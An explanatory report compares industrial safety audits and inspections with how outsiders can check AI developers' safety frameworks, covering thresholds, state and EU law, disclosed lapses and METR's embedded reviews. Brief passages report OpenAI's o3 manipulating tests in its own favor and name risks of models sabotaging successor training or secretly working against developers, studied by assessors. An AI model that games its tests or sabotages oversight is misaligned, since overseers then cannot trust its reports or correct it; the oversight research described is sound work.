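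The existing system had strict rules. Auditors needed certain degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had evidently skipped measurements.

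The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

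Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit, many of them just below it. The changes reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report.

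Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not say how much each one contributed. They argued that the parts depended on one another, because auditors paid a higher fee could still take the money and misreport, and random rechecks would do little if a plant could still dismiss an auditor who told the truth. Pollution is also easy to study this way because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, whereas a repeated hazard analysis can't be expected to produce the same number. But the method would work for checking many parts of a refinery's safety system, such as whether an alarm sounds or whether a repair marked as complete was done. At Texas City, rechecking a few closed repair orders could have exposed the broken high-level alarm.

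The results also help explain why BP's funding did not discredit the Baker Panel. The panel did its work once and published it, whereas an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to keep the client happy.

### Do random inspections make workplaces safer?

Government inspectors are not paid by the companies they inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied the effect of their visits by comparing 409 workplaces that California had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs.

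The same researchers then studied a larger federal program in which OSHA used a lottery to select workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, again a 9 percent reduction. The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. In that analysis, being chosen for inspection reduced injuries by 3 percent over about four years among 13,251 workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. The 3 percent figure probably understates the benefit, because OSHA did not inspect every workplace it had chosen and later inspected about a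 quarter of the others.

Inspections look cheap even at the low estimate of how many injuries they prevent. OSHA spent about $3,400 on each one. Arnold Ventures gives a figure of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection for workplaces that OSHA visited, which works out to about $4,250 per injury prevented. At the higher estimate of 2.4, the cost is about $1,400 per injury prevented.

These experiments measured injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. A similar trial for major accidents would be close to impossible. Suppose that a refinery has an explosion once every 50 years on average and that good inspections would halve the rate. Each group would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 + 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01)², or roughly 2,350, refinery-years of operation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In a country with 150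 refineries, half of them inspected, the trial would take about 31 years. The case for long process safety inspections therefore rests on what inspectors find and on indirect evidence from injuries and pollution.

### What each check costs and how a company can game it

| Check | What it can show about practice | Effort | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Missing, late or outdated paperwork | A few days or weeks | Fill in the forms before the auditor arrives |
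| Certification paid for by the company | Whether the required systems exist | About $500 per audit in Gujarat under the old rules | Hire a lenient auditor |
| Long expert inspection | The state of equipment, and whether repairs took place | 80 to 150 days a year at a British refinery | Prepare for announced visits and steer inspectors toward the best units |
| Anonymous survey | How widespread fear, pressure and distrust are | 65 statements put to 10,298 people at BP | Coach staff, or reward managers for good scores |
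| Confidential interviews | Why people depart from the rules | 60 to 90 minutes for each hourly worker at BP | Influence who appears on the list |
| Published indicators | Trends in leaks and overdue work | Low once the company collects the data | Estimate a leak at just under the reporting threshold |
| Protected reports | Particular hazards that workers have noticed | A permanent office to receive and assess them | Find out who complained and make an example of them |

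Long inspections, confidential interviews and protected reports reveal the most about daily work. A survey covers more people but records only their opinions, and published indicators depend on honest counting. Document audits and certificates mainly show that a company can produce a written system on request. They have some value, because an inspector has nothing to enforce without a written procedure, but they are poor evidence that anyone follows the procedure.

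A check is harder to game when an outsider compares two independent sources. BP could have coached workers before a survey, but it would have had more trouble making their answers match private interviews, maintenance records and the condition of the pipes. The outsider need not check everything. In Gujarat the engineers rechecked only a fifth of the readings, which was enough because the auditors could not tell which ones would be rechecked. An inspector with two weeks at a refinery would probably learn more by choosing 20 closed repair orders at random and visiting the equipment than by reading every procedure.

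Such a check still tests only whether people follow the existing rules. At Texas City, the documents did not mention the danger of overfilling the tower. To find it, someone with enough engineering knowledge had to ask what else could go wrong, as ExxonMobil later did in its own review of vessels.

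## What can be checked about AI developers' safety frameworks today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, publish their safety frameworks and some of their test results. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises. An outsider can therefore check what a company promised, and sometimes whether its reasoning is sound. It is much harder to check whether staff applied a particular safeguard to a particular model.

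### How the frameworks work

All three frameworks follow a similar sequence. The company describes a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe and sets a threshold for it. Staff test new models against the threshold, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company publishes some account of the result.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, 2026, has four main thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve existing protections, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and security controls against theft of the model. The second threshold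 concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the third concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors.

The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the most precise. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. In Anthropic's illustration, the effective computing power behind its models grows 9-fold in an ordinary year, so it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year at double speed.

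Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't, because a company that paused alone might let less careful competitors set the pace. Its safety roadmap sets public goals against which it will grade itself, but it calls these "not hard commitments." It also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

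The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, whose decisions the board can overrule. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly.

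Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. Under the September 2025 version, staff run tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to the public. The company also does this before some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

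| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Who decides | Anthropic's management | OpenAI's leadership, on its advisory group's advice | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Main public account | Risk reports and system cards | System cards | Model cards and framework reports |
| What mostly stays internal | Unredacted risk reports, staff surveys and monitoring data | The full capability and safeguard reports | The full safety cases and reviews |

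System cards and model cards describe a model's tests and known risks, and companies usually publish them with the model. They can show that a company ran a test and what score the model got. Readers normally cannot see which tests staff dropped, what people argued about inside the company, or how a safeguard works day to day after release.

Anthropic publishes the most about how its framework works in practice. Its second risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, can request an outside review of such reports and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) describes these powers on its policy updates page, where it also announced wider channels for staff to report breaches of the policy.

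The rules also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It publishes the old versions, so readers can check which one was in force on a given day, but a commitment made a year ago may since have been removed.

### What the law requires

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research center GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The most direct is California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer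 that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, so a researcher who finds a breach cannot sue. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

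A company can still choose modest commitments or amend them. It can also keep its best-known framework separate from the one the law covers. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a departure from its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily breach California law.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they tell the authorities or certain people within the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them on what happens to their reports. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. Neither law gives much help to an engineer who complains that the company broke a voluntary promise without breaking the law or creating a catastrophic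 danger.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections.

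The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. Its safety chapter commits them to write a framework, carry it out and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. These duties began in August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU whistleblower protection for people who report breaches of the act began the same day.

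Regulators can learn more under these laws than the public can. Developers covered by SB 53 must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state's public records law does not require the office to release these summaries. The EU model reports go to the AI Office, and developers have to publish only summaries of them, and only in some circumstances. An outsider may therefore have to trust that a regulator has read a document and compared it with what the company does.

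### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its rules:

- It completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
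- Tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin, under which a model had to stay below a threshold even if a later one used six times as much computing power.

Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay probably mattered little, and staff used the time to improve the tests. The weak testing techniques mattered more, because a test that does not bring out a model's abilities can wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold. Anthropic began tracking such gaps, but it also extended the testing interval to six months, so the same delay would no longer count as a lapse.

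Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse in its August 2026 risk report. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and had revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers are the first protection the policy lists against this risk. A reader of the policy would have assumed they were working throughout, and could not have found the gap without information from Anthropic.

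The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to release. He thought better of Anthropic as a result, provided it was not leaving out the worst. This view is reasonable because a company that admits to lapses may be safer than one that admits to none, so judging companies by the number of lapses they admit would penalize the more honest one.

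### Changing the promise

A developer can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated the standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the change and called it minor, but the protection it then announced was weaker than readers of the previous version would have expected.

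The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went much further. Under the first version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a separation between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

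Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might change key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, so the rewrite did not violate the policy's text. The company also clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But a promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly because it still applies when pausing becomes expensive, and a company that is only free to pause may then choose not to.

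### Allegations against OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group cited framework wording that called for protections against deception or sabotage by models at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these protections were necessary only for models that could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such ability in this model, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

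The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what one sentence in the framework meant. Outsiders could see that there was a problem because both the framework and the system card were public. But OpenAI had written the sentence, interpreted it and judged whether the model was autonomous enough for the rule to apply.

Another complaint was that OpenAI gave outside testers little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had less time than with an earlier model, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor. OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety. In answers to a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life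 Institute (2025), an AI safety organization, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Both accounts can be true, since early access may be brief. The framework set no minimum time for outside testing, so a rushed test did not breach it, though it was a reason to trust the result less.

In Google's best-known case, the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google DeepMind told *Time* that it was meeting those commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. Anyone could confirm the dates, but whether the delay broke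 a promise depended on whether an experimental model open to the public counted as a release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Besides testing models, METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk since 2025, starting with a pilot report on sabotage. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR see evidence that the public could not. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, and expected the company to revise the public version afterward.

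In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could fully automate it.

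Anthropic's report depended heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers could follow METR's criticism of the reasoning but could not repeat its check of the evidence.

The next dispute was over whether Anthropic had reached the threshold of doubled progress. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with METR's disclosures about the private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated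 from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement accurately described the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. In Anthropic's illustration, a speed-up of 1.97 would multiply effective computing power by 9^1.97, or about 76, in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. No available measurement is good enough to tell the two apart.

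METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On the same day, it published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarized the figures, which METR based mainly on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

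| Measure | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was very unsure. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether the speed-up had reached exactly two, because the confidence interval extends well to either side of that number.

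Anthropic's policy also applies when the company *expects* progress to double, so it did not have to wait for a better measurement. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not establish that. The policy links this threshold to stricter monitoring and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

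### How much access METR had, and what Anthropic removed

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

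Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company wanted evaluators with relevant expertise who held no shares in it and did not depend on it financially. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require redactions.

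In its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

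Anthropic's reason is credible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors and could make the race between AI developers more dangerous. Withholding those details also protects Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Because of the redactions, readers had to rely on METR's judgment about evidence that METR itself thought open to several interpretations. Earlier redactions had been much less important. In a comment on METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the missing material, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it had affected the conclusions.

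Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and had no authority that the company could not withdraw. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a shared research center that also hosted some of those employees.

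METR's record since then answers part of this. It announced that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold and told readers how much evidence it had removed, which an evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. METR also receives no fee, which removes one of the pressures that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it, and METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not hold up against a developer determined to game them.

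METR's November work also covered only part of the role that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described in September. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies followed their safety practices and commitments, and to report incidents. METR estimated the pace of research and reviewed the company's argument about risk. Neither task requires checking whether a classifier ran every day or whether staff met each requirement of the policy.

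### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising outside researchers "employee level" access too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
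- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

The assessors can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models, source code and training data, but each gets only what its assignment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the program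 much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge, though he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought this plausible, but also suggested that Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

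Narrow assignments have some advantages. A small team with a definite question and the right data can often learn more than one with general access and no plan, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But none of the four assignments is a general check of whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. They mainly concern models that might misbehave and don't cover, for example, whether OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons work as described.

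The publication rules also limit how the assessors can use interviews. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes. But if an employee tells an assessor that a team skipped a required test, that may have no effect on the public report unless there is a record of the omission or OpenAI agrees that it happened. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

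## Judging an AI safety framework by the lessons of the BP cases

The BP investigations give an assessor inside an AI company, or an investor or journalist outside it, a good starting list of what to ask for, because most of the gaps between BP's documents and its practice left evidence that somebody could have looked for. The list combines two kinds of review that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. A compliance review examines whether a company follows its framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework, as the company carries it out, is good enough for the risk. Texas City would have failed both, since staff skipped the required review for nine trailers and the review's method underestimated the danger.

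### Seven questions for a developer

| Question | What happened at BP | What would help answer it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover the hazard? | Hazard analyses never considered liquid shooting from the stack | The dangers staff considered and rejected, with reasons |
| Does it cover internal use and contractors? | Major accident studies left out rented rigs | The models, uses and outside firms each rule covers |
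| Is it in force? | The Macondo team used a planning process from 2001 | The date each team began using it |
| What record shows that staff did each step? | A trainee signed off steps without knowing whether anyone had done them | Data that only the work itself could produce |
| Which measures affect pay? | Injury rates did, overdue safety work did not | Bonus terms for the people who approve releases |
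| Who hears bad news unedited? | A report to the chief executive left out three deaths | A route from testers to the board that bypasses product managers |
| How many action items are overdue? | Texas City had closed only 33% of those from incident investigations | The number open, and the age of the oldest |

The question about hazards is the hardest to answer from outside, because a reader cannot see a hazard that nobody wrote down. Refinery teams use process hazard analysis to look for hazards they might otherwise miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that AI developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, examines how people and equipment control one another and what happens when that control fails. Nancy Leveson, who developed it,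 sat on the Baker Panel. In her wider approach, "the interests and attitudes of management" matter as well as the engineering, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies that approach to AI.

Other industries also keep hazard logs, which list each danger and can assign the work of reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says AI developers are well placed to do the same, since they already publish tests and describe risks in their system cards. But the Macondo risk register was such a log, and it listed the cost of losing control of the well as no more than $3 million. For anyone who gets to see a developer's log, the first thing to check is the worst outcome listed for each danger.

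A framework's scope is easier to check. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks, and reported that it mostly left out companies' internal use of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to internal deployment. Contractors raise a similar problem, because the firms that prepare training data, host a model or test it may each work under their own rules, as Transocean's crew did.

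Outsiders seldom see bonus terms. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes two warning signs in AI organizations: targets that reward releases and growth, and safety reviews that cannot block a launch. Changing the bonus formula might not be enough, because employees who own shares may gain from a launch however their bonuses are calculated. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people became dishonest as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a rise in an AI company's market value could have this effect.

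People who receive a warning may change the test that produced it instead of fixing the problem. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adjusting a test after a worrying score.

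It also matters whether the person who hears the news can act on it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Appointing an official critic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or the group treated it as a formality.

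### One commitment, worked through

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test, before releasing a new model, whether the model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then releases a model and reports that it stayed below the threshold.

The promise covers a novice who asks for help, but not an expert, someone who steals the model, or a customer who retrains it to remove its refusals. It also leaves out what the model could do once someone connects it to laboratory software. Kroll and colleagues stress that disasters often happen while every component works as intended, so a model that passes a test on its own may still be dangerous when combined with other tools. An outsider should ask whether the company deals with these cases elsewhere in its framework or has good reasons to omit them.

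The word "releasing" makes the model's release the deadline for the test. If employees and contractors use the model for three months before its release, a test in the final week comes too late to protect anyone during those months. The outsider should also compare the date of the promise with the date the test was ready. A company that adopted the rule in January and finished building its test in June had a rule but no finished test in the months between.

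The word "substantially" also makes the developer's promise hard to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to tell whether companies had kept them. The developer could give two groups of novices a harmless stand-in task, let only one group use the model, and set the threshold at, say, a doubling of the success rate. Homewood and colleagues similarly want companies to state when they will consult experts, rather than that they "may".

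Suppose that a week before launch, a tester notices that the model does much better when it gets more attempts at each question. If her manager's bonus depends on the launch date, he has a reason to put this off until the next model. If he also writes the summary for the executives, they may read only that the model passed. A careful company would send the tester's own report to someone who can delay the launch, and would make repeating the test with more attempts an action item due before release. An outsider could then ask whether the same item was already open after the previous model. At Texas City, a recommendation for more supervision of startups had been open since 2001.

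### A completed test or a completed form

The difference between the two lies in the material behind the signature:

| What a reviewer checks | A completed form | A completed test |
|---|---|---|
| Which model staff tested | A product name | A digital fingerprint that matches the released version |
| The result | "Below threshold" | Every answer, including those from failed and repeated runs |
| The pass mark | A figure in the final report | A figure that staff recorded before they saw the results |
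| When the work happened | A dated signature | Computer logs whose length and cost fit the number of attempts |
| Problems | None | Crashes, disagreements between graders, and how staff settled them |
| The decision | An approval | A record of who read the results, and when |

Long technical work usually produces some problems, so a test record without any is grounds for doubt, though the test is not necessarily fake. The work order system at the Texas City refinery could show that a job was closed and what it had cost. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described it as mainly an accounting program that lacked crucial information on the causes of failures and whether repairs had succeeded.

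Even a genuine test can give a false reading, as the level transmitter did. A reviewer can check for this by running the same test on a model that already has the dangerous ability, or a harmless stand-in for it. If that model also scores low, the test cannot detect the ability, so a low score for the new model is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

A random sample that the reviewer picks can be enough, as in the Gujarat pollution audits. If one in five records in a large file has no real work behind it, a random sample of 20 will include at least one such record 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only one in 20 records is like this, the chance falls to 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a small sample is much better at exposing a common problem than a rare one.

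Private interviews can reveal what the records leave out, but Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation or think nothing will change. The company's lawyers may also worry that a review showing managers knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. That risk gives the company reason to fix problems quickly, but also to avoid putting them in writing.

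### Why publication is weak evidence

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published a framework. Publication alone reveals little about whether a company is careful. Suppose that 90 percent of careful companies publish a framework and 80 percent of careless companies do too. Publication then multiplies the odds that a company is careful by only 90/80, or 1.125. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the company is careful at 1.125/2.125, or 53 percent.

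All the figures in this table are invented:

| Evidence | Share of careful companies | Share of careless companies | Ratio favoring "careful" | Chance of "careful," starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 90% | 80% | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |
| Publishes none | 10% | 20% | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| Passes a demanding audit | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Fails a demanding audit | 10% | 80% | 0.125 to 1 | 11% |
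| Passes a lenient audit | 95% | 85% | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |

The demanding audit is informative because careless companies usually fail it. Matching it would take 13 independent pieces of evidence as weak as publication, since 1.125¹³ is about 4.6. Thirteen policy documents from one company would not be enough, because they are not independent if the same people write them for the same readers. The lenient audit is no stronger evidence than publication.

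Failing to publish is more informative than publishing in this example, because it is rarer. But as laws require every large developer to publish a framework, the ratio for those companies approaches 1 to 1, and publication stops distinguishing between them. The five BP refineries were already in that position. They all worked under the same group policies, so nobody could have used those policies to tell the better-run refineries from Texas City.

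Frameworks differ in their contents. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. A weak framework shows that a company has promised little, but a strong one is only limited evidence that the company operates safely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that many of BP's and Transocean's policies at the time of the Macondo blowout would have satisfied the federal safety management rules introduced afterward.

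### Announced revisions and silent departures

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Weakening a commitment is different from breaking it, though the two are easy to confuse. If a company openly revises a rule and follows the new version, its framework still describes what staff do, even though they may now do less for safety. Readers can no longer rely on the published text once staff depart from a rule that remains in it.

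BP openly revised its rules when it replaced the trailer workbook with exclusion zones, but the Macondo team silently departed from them when it made changes to the pressure test without a management of change review.

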